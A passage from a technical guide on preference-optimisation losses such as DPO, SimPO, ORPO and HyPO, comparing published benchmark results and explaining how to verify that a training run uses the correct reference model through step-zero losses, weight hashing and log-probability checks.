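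Under SimPO and ORPO, the policy already ranks this pair correctly, because the chosen text has a log-probability of −0.79 per token and the rejected text −1.06. CPO compares summed log-probabilities, and by that measure the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin. ORPO's loss on this pair comes mostly from the supervised fine-tuning term, with a small contribution from the preference term.

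The likelihood term constrains the chosen completion's log-probability itself, whereas a margin constrains only its difference from the rejected completion's. It also raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token after a good answer, which directly counteracts the run-on answers described above. If you write CPO yourself, it's worth checking how your code scales this term, because a sum over tokens would put it at 118 for the example pair and the preference loss would have little effect.

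SimPO has no such term, and its optimum can lie far from the starting policy. If 75% of raters prefer the chosen completion, the optimal difference between the two average log-probabilities is $(\gamma + \ln 3)/\beta$, or 0.80 per token with the settings above. The SFT model starts the example pair at 0.20. If the policy reaches 0.80 only by lowering the rejected completion's summed log-probability, that sum falls from −100 to −160, and the summed margin grows by 60. DPO would allow the same change at a beta of about 0.018, close to the 0.01 and 0.02 that Liu and colleagues found best. In this example, at least, SimPO limits the policy much more loosely than DPO does at the customary beta of 0.1, so comparing the two at these settings also compares different limits on how far the policy can move.

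Without a reference model, the learning rate matters more because no offset reduces a pair's updates as the policy moves away from the SFT model. Yuan and colleagues report that all the methods they trained were most sensitive to the peak learning rate and beta, and they searched learning rates only between $5\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$. They left length normalisation out of their own method because they found it sensitive to hyperparameters.

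Precomputing the reference log-probabilities frees the same memory as switching to a reference-free loss and keeps DPO intact, which weakens the memory argument for reference-free losses. These losses still avoid one scoring pass over the data, and ORPO also avoids a separate SFT stage.

### Comparisons with a tuned DPO

The *SimPO* paper reports gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. ORPO scored 14.7 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 13.42 for Zephyr, a DPO model trained from the same kind of Mistral checkpoint.

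However, Zephyr used a beta of 0.1. Liu and colleagues lowered beta to 0.01, which raised DPO's score to 16.25 and put it ahead of ORPO. They took ORPO's score from the public leaderboard and describe the setting only as comparable. DPO's 1.6-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method, but good evidence that the original ranking depended on an undertuned baseline.

SimPO's lead is harder to explain away. Yuan and colleagues gave every method they reproduced the same small search, with two learning rates and two values of beta. These are their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

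| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, own SFT | 22.6 | 27.3 | 13.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.1 | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, own SFT | 24.3 | 30.7 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.9 | 46.0 | 38.1 |

SimPO beat DPO in all four settings and in three more, which used a different dataset, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model and Qwen2.5 7B. On Arena-Hard, it beat DPO in six of the seven settings. CPO lost to DPO in every row, despite its likelihood term.

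The search was not entirely even. Yuan and colleagues picked the configuration with the lowest validation loss, but losses at different betas aren't comparable. In the first section, the same policy had a loss of 0.654 on the example pair at a beta of 0.01 and 0.371 at 0.1. Choosing by loss tends to favour the higher beta, which is the wrong direction for DPO. The Llama 3 model with its own SFT seems to be an exception, since its ranking accuracy matches that of a run at 0.01. Yuan and colleagues also used some checkpoints that the SimPO team had released, so not every score comes from their own search.

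DPO baselines also vary widely between teams. For Llama 3 8B with its own SFT, the *SimPO* paper reports 18.2 points for DPO, while Yuan and colleagues report 24.3 with nominally the same data. The 6.1-point gap between these two plain DPO runs is nearly as large as the biggest gain over DPO that the *SimPO* paper claims.

In Pan and colleagues' runs, where DPO's best beta was as low as 0.005, SimPO beat DPO on both models they had supervised fine-tuned (SFT) themselves but lost on both instruct models. Overall, SimPO is a serious competitor to DPO when you start from your own SFT model, but the results for instruct models conflict. Length-normalised DPO did better in *Tulu 3*, which suggests also trying length normalisation with the reference model kept, since SimPO adds length normalisation and removes the reference model at the same time.

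Dropping the reference model may reduce general ability. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO lowered the score on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, from 77.3 to 72.5, while DPO lowered it to 76.4. On HellaSwag, another such test, SimPO lowered the score by 3.0 points and DPO raised it by 1.6. One would expect this from a policy with no pull towards its starting point. But on the other three models, SimPO's average over six benchmarks was within 0.7 points of DPO's, so the drop isn't consistent across models.

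### Dropping the reference only on pessimistic pairs

HyPO, the modified loss that Yuan and colleagues combined with a SimPO-trained reference, sets only the negative reference margins to zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(m_\theta-\max(0,\,m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\Big)$$

In code, only the last line differs between the three losses:

```
policy_margin = policy_chosen - policy_rejected
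ref_margin    = ref_chosen - ref_rejected

z = beta * (policy_margin - ref_margin)                # DPO
z = beta * policy_margin                               # no reference
z = beta * (policy_margin - ref_margin.clamp(min=0))   # HyPO
```

The change needs no new reference values, so an existing DPO cache still works. The table adds a second pair, which the reference model ranks correctly by a margin of 20. In both pairs, training has raised the policy margin by 8, and beta is 0.1.

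| Pair | Reference margin | Policy margin | Weight in DPO | Weight without reference | Weight in HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example pair | −20 | −12 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Pair the reference ranks correctly | +20 | +28 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

HyPO gives each pair the larger of DPO's weight and the reference-free weight. Yuan and colleagues call it "premature satisfaction" when DPO's weight shrinks on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. They keep the reference offset on pairs that the reference ranks correctly because they consider it a useful anchor.

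Their cleanest test changes only this operation. They trained the same Llama 3 8B SFT model with DPO and with HyPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback, using the SFT model as the reference and a beta of 0.01. HyPO ranked 60.4% of validation pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO. In direct comparisons on AlpacaEval, HyPO's answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time, which is more than three standard errors above 50%. Training times differed by no more than about 1%.

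The headline results add the SimPO-trained reference and a constant $h$ of 10, the "home advantage", which comes off every margin, much like SimPO's target. The steps for the model with its own SFT are:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| DPO plus a likelihood term on the chosen completion | 26.1 | 21.9 |
| HyPO, SFT model as reference | 28.8 | 28.5 |
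| HyPO, SFT model as reference, with $h$ | 29.3 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | 30.7 | 26.2 |
| HyPO, SimPO-trained reference | 33.2 | 32.5 |
| HyPO, SimPO-trained reference, with $h$ | 34.7 | 33.6 |

The method in the second row is a natural alternative to HyPO, since it adds to DPO the term that ORPO and CPO rely on. Yuan and colleagues tried five weights for this term, and the best, 0.03, gave a gain of only 1.8 points.

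HyPO on its own beat DPO but scored below SimPO on the length-controlled measure. It beat SimPO only with a SimPO-trained reference, which requires a SimPO run first. The table has no row for plain DPO with that reference. Pan and colleagues ran that combination on other models and gained 1.2 to 5.0 points over SimPO without clipping any margins. HyPO's lead over SimPO, 4.0 points here and 3.5 on the instruct model, is within that range, so the reference could account for the entire lead.

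There is also no run that uses the same beta, no length normalisation, and a reference margin of zero on every pair, so it is unclear whether keeping the reference on the correctly ranked pairs helps.

Length may explain part of HyPO's advantage over DPO, because clipping makes HyPO train harder on pairs where the raters chose the longer answer. At a beta of 0.01, the example pair's reference margin of −20 shifts the scaled margin by only 0.2, and clipping raises its initial weight from 0.50 to 0.55. The change is large only when the reference margin is in the hundreds, which mostly happens when the completions differ in length. If the chosen completion has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, both with a reference log-probability of −0.9 per token, the reference margin is −180 and clipping raises the initial weight to 0.86. If the shorter completion is the chosen one, the margin is +180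 and the weight stays at 0.50.

The scores fit this suspicion. Clipping alone added 4.5 points to the length-controlled win rate and 6.6 to the raw win rate. On Mistral 7B Instruct, the complete method beat DPO by 3.8 points with length control and by 16.5 without it. A simple test would be to apply HyPO to length-normalised margins. The example pair would then have a reference margin of +0.2 and keep its reference.

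Yuan and colleagues list label noise as a limitation. When the label is wrong and the reference model is right, the pair looks pessimistic, and HyPO pushes the policy towards the worse answer with a weight of 0.77 instead of 0.31. This hardly matters when labels are carefully checked, but it could outweigh the benefit of HyPO when they are crowd-sourced.

One of their ablations suggests how noisy all these scores are. They replaced the hard maximum with a smooth curve, and the smoothest version scored 48.3 on the instruct model, compared with 49.5 for the default. The two curves differ by less than 0.7 in the reference margin, or 0.07 after scaling at a beta of 0.1. A change that small in the loss shouldn't lower the score by 1.2 points, so differences of that size are probably due to chance.

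### Misleading option names

TRL's current DPO configuration no longer has a `reference_free` option, so an old script that sets it should fail with an unknown-argument error. Deleting the argument lets the script run, but it will then train with ordinary DPO, which uses a reference model. Libraries that copied TRL's older loss, such as Cerebras's, may still offer the option. In those libraries, it leaves the reference model you provided out of the loss, but the trainer may still load and run that model. Anyone who turns the option on to save memory should check GPU memory use.

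The option `loss_type="sigmoid_norm"` is most likely length-normalised DPO, which uses a reference model and which open-instruct calls `dpo_norm`. It is easy to mistake for SimPO, which doesn't use one, because Hugging Face credits the option to the SimPO paper and describes it as dividing by the number of tokens. However, the entry for the setting that chooses the type of divergence between policy and reference lists `sigmoid_norm` among the losses built on the difference between the two rewards, which TRL defines relative to the reference. The list isn't conclusive, because it also includes `sft`, a plain likelihood loss that doesn't use that difference.

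You can check whether your installed version subtracts the SFT model's log-probabilities by reading its loss function, or by looking at the first loss of a short run with beta at 5. If it does, every pair starts at 0.693. Otherwise, the example pair starts at 0.313 and the losses for other pairs vary widely. At TRL's default beta of 0.1, this test would be of little use, since the example pair would start at 0.683 even without a reference.

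That default is also wrong for training with `sigmoid_norm`. With the reference subtracted, the example pair's margins differ by 0.073 per token, which a beta of 0.1 scales to 0.007. The gradient weight is then 0.498 and barely changes during the run, so every pair gets nearly the same weight regardless of how well the policy has learned it.

For actual SimPO, TRL has a separate trainer. According to Hugging Face's *CPO Trainer* documentation, SimPO is a loss type of the CPO trainer, which is in the library's experimental module:

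```
from trl.experimental.cpo import CPOConfig, CPOTrainer

args = CPOConfig(loss_type="simpo", cpo_alpha=0.0,
                 beta=2.0, simpo_gamma=0.5)
```

The `cpo_alpha` setting, which is easy to forget, weights CPO's likelihood term. A run meant to reproduce SimPO needs `cpo_alpha=0.0`. With the `simpo` loss, any other value gives a hybrid that Hugging Face calls CPO-SimPO and recommends for its stability. The hybrid may well be the better choice. With `cpo_alpha=0.0` and the trainer's ordinary logistic loss instead of `simpo`, you should get the plain reference-free loss that `reference_free` used to provide.

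## Checking that the reference is correct

A run with the wrong reference model can look normal until someone tests the reference. Most of the tests take minutes, and you can run the quickest before the first update.

### The step-zero test

If the reference is the model that training starts from, the run should begin with both implicit rewards at 0 and a loss of 0.693. In TRL you can check this by evaluating before you train:

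```
trainer = DPOTrainer(model="sft-model", args=args,
                     train_dataset=data, eval_dataset=held_out)
print(trainer.evaluate())          # before trainer.train()
# eval_loss               0.693
# eval_rewards/chosen     0.0
# eval_rewards/rejected   0.0
```

The training log is less suitable because, by default, the first entry from Hugging Face's trainer averages the loss over 10 steps, so it includes the effect of nine updates. If you set `logging_steps=1`, the first entry is the loss before any update.

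Coding agents used this test in March 2026 while rewriting the DPO code of Levanter, a JAX training library. According to their *DPO LoRA Codex Logbook*, the new code crashed on multi-host hardware because of how it passed the frozen reference to the compiled training step. After fixing this, they launched the same run in two regions, and both copies had an evaluation loss of 0.693 at step zero.

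Other losses have their own starting values:

| Loss | First loss when policy and reference are equal |
|---|---|
| DPO, summed or length-normalised | 0.693 |
| IPO with beta at 0.1 | 25 |
| Hinge | 1 |
| KTO with equal weights for good and bad completions | 0.5 |

Mixture-of-experts models can start with a slightly higher loss because TRL adds a load-balancing loss with a default weight of 0.001. If you combine several losses, the logged total is their weighted sum, so the chosen and rejected rewards are easier to check.

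### Why the first accuracy can be 0

TRL counts a pair as correct only if the chosen completion has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. At step zero, if the policy and reference passes round identically, both rewards are exactly 0, so every pair is a tie and `rewards/accuracies` is 0. This is common when a live reference scores the same batch with the same code as the policy.

If the passes round differently, as they often do with stored values, each reward is a tiny positive or negative number. The difference between the two rewards in a pair is then about equally likely to be positive or negative, so the accuracy is near 0.5. Exact ties lower it. If 40% of pairs tie and rounding determines the sign for the rest, the accuracy is about 0.3. On a batch of eight pairs, chance alone moves the accuracy by about 0.18 either way, so you can learn almost nothing about the reference from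 the first value.

### A worked fault

Suppose the policy starts from the SFT model, which gives the example pair −120 and −100, but the code uses a pretrained base model as reference. This can happen through a wrong path or the adapter trap described earlier. Take a base model that gives the pair −150 and −125, a slightly different one from the model in the adapter section. With beta at 0.1:

| | Policy | Reference (wrong) | Implicit reward |
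|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen completion | −120 | −150 | 3.0 |
| Rejected completion | −100 | −125 | 2.5 |
| Margin | −20 | −25 | 0.5 |

The first loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.474$, and the gradient weight is 0.38 instead of 0.50. Someone who sees only the loss might mistake the low value for a good result.

The rewards are more informative than the loss. Both rewards are far above 0 because SFT made both completions more probable, which suggests that the reference has had less training than the policy. If you swapped the two paths, making the base model the policy, the rewards would be −3.0 and −2.5 and the loss would be 0.974.

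The fault may also not show up in the loss. If the base model gave the rejected completion a log-probability of −130, the reference margin would be −20, the same as the policy's. The loss would then be exactly 0.693, even though both rewards would be 3.0. The margins won't match on every pair in a real dataset, but differences of opposite sign can partly cancel in the average loss, so the rewards are worth checking too.

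### What the test cannot catch

An initial loss of 0.693 and rewards of 0 show that the policy and the reference agree, but not that either is the SFT model. The values would be the same if a restart loaded a half-trained checkpoint into both, or if both started from the pretrained base.

The remedy is to compute the SFT model's log-probabilities for a few dozen fixed pairs once, in a separate script, and save them. The policy should reproduce these values at the start of every run. For the example pair, they are −120 and −100, so a policy that gives −118 and −106 has clearly had some DPO training already.

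A related mistake is to pass the same Python object as both models:

```
trainer = DPOTrainer(model=model, ref_model=model, ...)   # wrong
```

If the policy and reference are the same model object and the trainer doesn't make its own copy, every update to the policy also changes the reference. The run still passes the step-zero test, but the loss stays at 0.693 at every step. If gradients also flow through the reference pass, the two gradients cancel and the policy never changes. TRL contributors added an error for shared objects to three of its other trainers, including the one for online DPO. In your own loop, `assert reference is not policy` does the same, but it isn't suitable for adapter runs, where sharing one model is deliberate.

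TRL's developers have also blocked another way of getting an unintended reference. The release notes *DPO important fixes* list a change that raises an error if you pass both a `ref_model` and a `peft_config`, probably because the model without its adapter already serves as the reference. Version 0.9.4 had a `force_use_ref_model` option that, judging by its name, lifts that restriction, so a script that sets it needs a closer look.

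### When a non-zero start is correct

A run should start at a non-zero value, and so fail the step-zero test, if its reference differs from the initial policy. This happens when the reference is a stronger model, when it has already been trained on the same preferences, or when a second training stage keeps the SFT model as its reference. Thinking Machines, the AI company behind the fine-tuning service Tinker, provides a `reference_model_name` setting for such cases, which defaults to the initial weights.

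When the reference differs from the starting policy, you can compute the expected initial loss by scoring a few dozen pairs with both models outside the trainer and averaging the losses. You can then compare that average with the trainer's initial loss on the same pairs. If a stronger reference model gives the example pair log-probabilities of −110 and −115, the initial rewards are −1.0 and +1.5 and the loss is 2.58. If the trainer starts this pair at 0.693, it is not using the model you supplied.

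A new adapter is not one of these exceptions, since it should have no effect until training begins. When the base model is the reference, Levanter will not start unless one of LoRA's two matrices is zero.

### Comparing stored and live log-probabilities

With a precomputed reference, the step-zero test also covers the stored values, but only as an average over many pairs. A direct comparison finds individual bad rows. Load the reference, score some pairs with the code that will score the policy, and subtract:

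```
for pair in sample:
    live = completion_logps(reference, pair.ids, pair.mask)   # chosen, rejected
    stored = torch.tensor(store[pair.key], device=live.device)
    diff = (live - stored).abs().max().item()
    if diff > tolerance:
        print(pair.key, live.tolist(), stored.tolist())
```

Scoring the sample twice with the live reference, using different batch sizes, shows the ordinary rounding noise. Three times the largest difference is a reasonable tolerance. With the per-token noise estimated earlier, the chosen completion of the example pair would typically differ by about 0.1, which suggests a tolerance of about 0.3. The errors this check looks for are much larger. Truncating that completion in only one of the passes moved its log-probability by 40.

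(A cache stored in bf16 can slip under this limit. You can recognise it by eye, because values between −64 and −128 are all multiples of 0.5.)

Which pairs you check matters more than how many. If 5% of the rows are wrong, a random sample of 50 pairs has an 8% chance of including none of them, but if 1% are wrong, that chance is 61%. Truncation errors affect only the longest pairs, and a shift in row numbers affects every row after it. A good sample therefore includes the ten longest pairs and the last ten rows, with the rest chosen at random.

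The plan in the *DPO LoRA Codex Logbook* also includes a check that the cache has as many rows as the dataset. This check is fast, but it doesn't detect rows in the wrong order.

### Hashing the reference weights

A frozen reference should have exactly the same weights at the end of the run as at the start. A hash turns all the weights into one short string that changes if any weight does:

```
def fingerprint(model):
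    h = hashlib.sha256()
    for name, p in sorted(model.named_parameters()):
        h.update(name.encode())
        h.update(p.detach().cpu().flatten().view(torch.uint8).numpy())
    return h.hexdigest()
```

The reference model's weights should have the same hash at the start and end of training as the freshly loaded SFT checkpoint, provided all three hashes are computed with the same number format and parameter names. If the reference's starting and ending hashes differ, the optimizer was probably given the reference's parameters. It's best to hash all the weights instead of one layer, because at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ most bf16 weights round back to their old values, and a small sample could miss the change.

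When you update the reference during training, you can check that it changes only at scheduled updates by hashing it before and after each one and once between updates. After a hard update, its hash should match the policy's if both models use the same format. If the hash never changes, the update interval may be longer than the run.

Sharding can make this test meaningless. Under DeepSpeed's ZeRO stage 3, each parameter is an empty placeholder on each GPU between passes, so a hash computed without gathering the weights covers only the parameter names and always matches. The code has to gather the weights before hashing them. TRL gathers them before it blends the policy into the reference, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by Mintlify.

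In an adapter run, the check should hash the frozen base weights and any reference adapter separately from the adapter in training. A callback is a convenient place to compute the hashes. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *How to write custom TrainerCallback functions with custom arguments?*, a user who combines QLoRA adapters with reference updates wants to log weights from a callback.

A hash can't detect an adapter layer that stays active during the reference pass, because the base weights never change. Scoring the fixed pairs with the reference at the start and end of the run catches both this and dropout.

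### Reading rewards and log-probabilities together

TRL logs the policy's log-probabilities as `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected`, next to the rewards. For a loss that sums over tokens, you can recover the reference's average from them:

$$\text{reference log-probability} = \text{policy log-probability} - \frac{\text{implicit reward}}{\beta}$$

For the example pair, partway through the run, this gives $-118 - 0.2/0.1 = -120$. In the worked fault it gives $-120 - 3.0/0.1 = -150$, so the log alone shows which model the trainer used. On a fixed evaluation set, the result should be the same at every evaluation, apart from rounding, for as long as the reference stays frozen. (This needs summed log-probabilities. Values near −1 instead of −100 are probably averages per token.)

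A negative reward isn't a problem. It means that the policy gives the completion a lower probability than the reference does, as a reply in the forum thread *DPOConfig* points out. A large positive reward is more suspicious, because a log-probability can't exceed 0. The chosen completion of the example pair starts at a log-probability of −120, so at beta 0.1 its reward can't exceed 12. A higher value would mean that the policy and the reference scored different tokens.

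In another thread, *DPO*, a user asks how to interpret a chosen reward that rises to 15 and a rejected reward that falls to −35. At TRL's default beta of 0.1, the policy's log-probabilities are on average 150 higher than the reference's for chosen completions and 350 lower for rejected ones. Since log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, this is possible only if the reference's average for the chosen completions is −150 or less. If it is, the reference may be fine, but the scaled margin of 50 leaves a typical pair with practically no gradient. The run went on longer than needed, or the learning rate was too high.

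Jumps are easier to interpret when you have both the rewards and the policy's log-probabilities. A scheduled reference update changes only the rewards. With TRL's default mixing weight of 0.6, for instance, the example pair's rewards shrink from +0.2 and −0.6 to about +0.08 and −0.24. If only the rewards jump at an unscheduled step, a restart has usually replaced the reference. If the log-probabilities jump too, the policy has changed, through a reload or an unstable update.

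### When both completions lose probability

The loss stays the same when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount, as the first section showed, and so does the accuracy. The rewards reveal the fall:

| | Policy log-probabilities | Implicit rewards | Scaled margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual case | −118 and −106 | +0.2 and −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Both 50 lower | −168 and −156 | −4.8 and −5.6 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

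The probability of the chosen completions can fall during training even with a correct reference, so a fall isn't evidence of a wrong one. Whether it harms the model depends on where the probability goes. The fall is harmless if the policy now writes better answers than either completion in the pair. Some fall is natural when a weaker model wrote the chosen completions.

The clearest evidence of harm is in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2025). Razin, Malladi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability shifted from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They trace the effect to pairs whose two completions have similar internal representations in the model. This makes sense for two refusals with nearly the same wording, since lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other and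 makes a different kind of answer more likely.

The reply in *DPOConfig* likewise mentions reports of "better margins, worse generations" when the pairs are too similar or the dataset is small. These reports are second-hand and include no numbers, but they agree with the refusal experiment. In the equal-distance comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues, higher log-probabilities went with better ratings, but this is weaker evidence because updating the reference may have helped in other ways.

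The fall is most worrying when the two completions are nearly identical, especially if they share a behavior you want to keep, such as refusing. In that case, you can sample answers to about a hundred prompts that call for the behavior and count how often it appears. It also helps to track the policy's loss on held-out SFT data, since a steep rise means that good answers in general are becoming less likely. The usual remedy is to add a likelihood term on the chosen completion, which current TRL supports with `loss_type=["sigmoid", "sft"]` and `loss_weights`. The forum reply suggests a weight of about 1.0, but 0.03 worked best for Yuan and colleagues, so it's worth trying small values first.

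### Comparing runs with different references

Rewards, margins, accuracies and losses all depend on the reference, so you can't use them to compare runs that have different ones. Here is the same policy, at −118 and −106 on the example pair, with three references and a beta of 0.1:

| Reference | Reference log-probabilities | Implicit rewards | Scaled margin | Loss | Counts as correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
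| SFT model | −120 and −100 | +0.2 and −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.371 | Yes |
| Base model | −150 and −125 | +3.2 and +1.9 | 1.3 | 0.241 | Yes |
| Stronger model | −110 and −115 | −0.8 and +0.9 | −1.7 | 1.868 | No |

In the worked fault, the wrong reference gives the best-looking numbers. To get comparable rewards, you can subtract the SFT model's stored log-probabilities from each finished policy's and leave out beta. It is better, though, to measure the finished models in ways that don't involve the training reference.

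One such measure is the KL divergence from the original SFT model. Lambert describes DPO's final distance as fixed by the dataset and beta, whereas online reinforcement learning applies its penalty to fresh samples. The DPO loop therefore doesn't measure the distance as it grows. The distance can be estimated by sampling answers from the trained policy, scoring each with both models, and averaging the differences in log-probability. The answers must be sampled at temperature 1, without top-p or top-k filtering. Averaging over the dataset's completions gives a different quantity. The log-ratios for the example pair are +2 and −6, which average to −2, but a KL divergence can't be negative. Longer answers add more terms, so the value per token is also worth reporting if the runs differ in answer length.

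Measuring output length requires only a tokenizer. The average number of tokens and the share of answers that reach the length limit without ending are worth recording, since a drop in end-of-sequence probability shows up there first.

A held-out win rate comes closest to measuring what you care about. Hugging Face's *Callbacks* page lists a judge and generation settings as inputs to TRL's `WinRateCallback`, which compares the policy's answers with those of the trainer's reference model, or of the initial model if there is no separate reference. If runs use different references, their win rates are measured against different answers. To compare runs, it is better to generate one fixed set of answers with the SFT model and judge every policy against it, using the same prompts and sampling settings. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so detecting small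 differences takes more prompts.

### From symptom to cause

The first four rows assume that the run should start with the policy and the reference equal.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards well above 0 at step zero | The reference is the pretrained base model | Recover the reference's log-probabilities from the log and compare them with the SFT model's |
| Both rewards well below 0 at step zero | The policy started from the base model, or the paths are swapped | Compare the policy's log-probabilities with the SFT model's |
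| Step-zero rewards near 0 for most pairs but large for some | Truncation differs between the passes, or the cache is out of order | Compare stored and live values on the longest and last pairs |
| Step-zero rewards that change when you score the same batch again | Dropout is on | Turn it off and score the batch twice |
| Loss of 0.693 at the start, but the policy doesn't match the recorded SFT values | Both models come from the wrong checkpoint, often after a restart | Compare the reference's hash with the SFT checkpoint's |
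| Loss stays at 0.693 while the policy's log-probabilities change | The policy serves as its own reference | Check whether both names point to one object, and whether stored values reach the loss |
| Loss stays near 0.693 and the log-probabilities barely change | The learning rate is too low, or no trainable weights reach the optimizer | Hash the trainable weights before and after a few steps |
| The recovered reference average drifts on a fixed evaluation set | The optimizer updates the reference, or an adapter stays on during its pass | Hash the weights, then score the fixed pairs again |
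| Rewards jump but log-probabilities don't | A scheduled update, or a new reference after a restart | Compare the step with the update schedule and the hash with the earlier one |
| The reference's hash never changes although updates are on | The interval exceeds the run, or the hash covers empty shards | Count the optimizer steps and gather the weights before hashing |
| A chosen reward above its ceiling | The two models scored different tokens | Compare token counts and masks |
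| Both completions lose probability while the margin grows | Ordinary DPO behavior, harmful in some datasets | Sample answers, and check their length and the loss on held-out SFT data |
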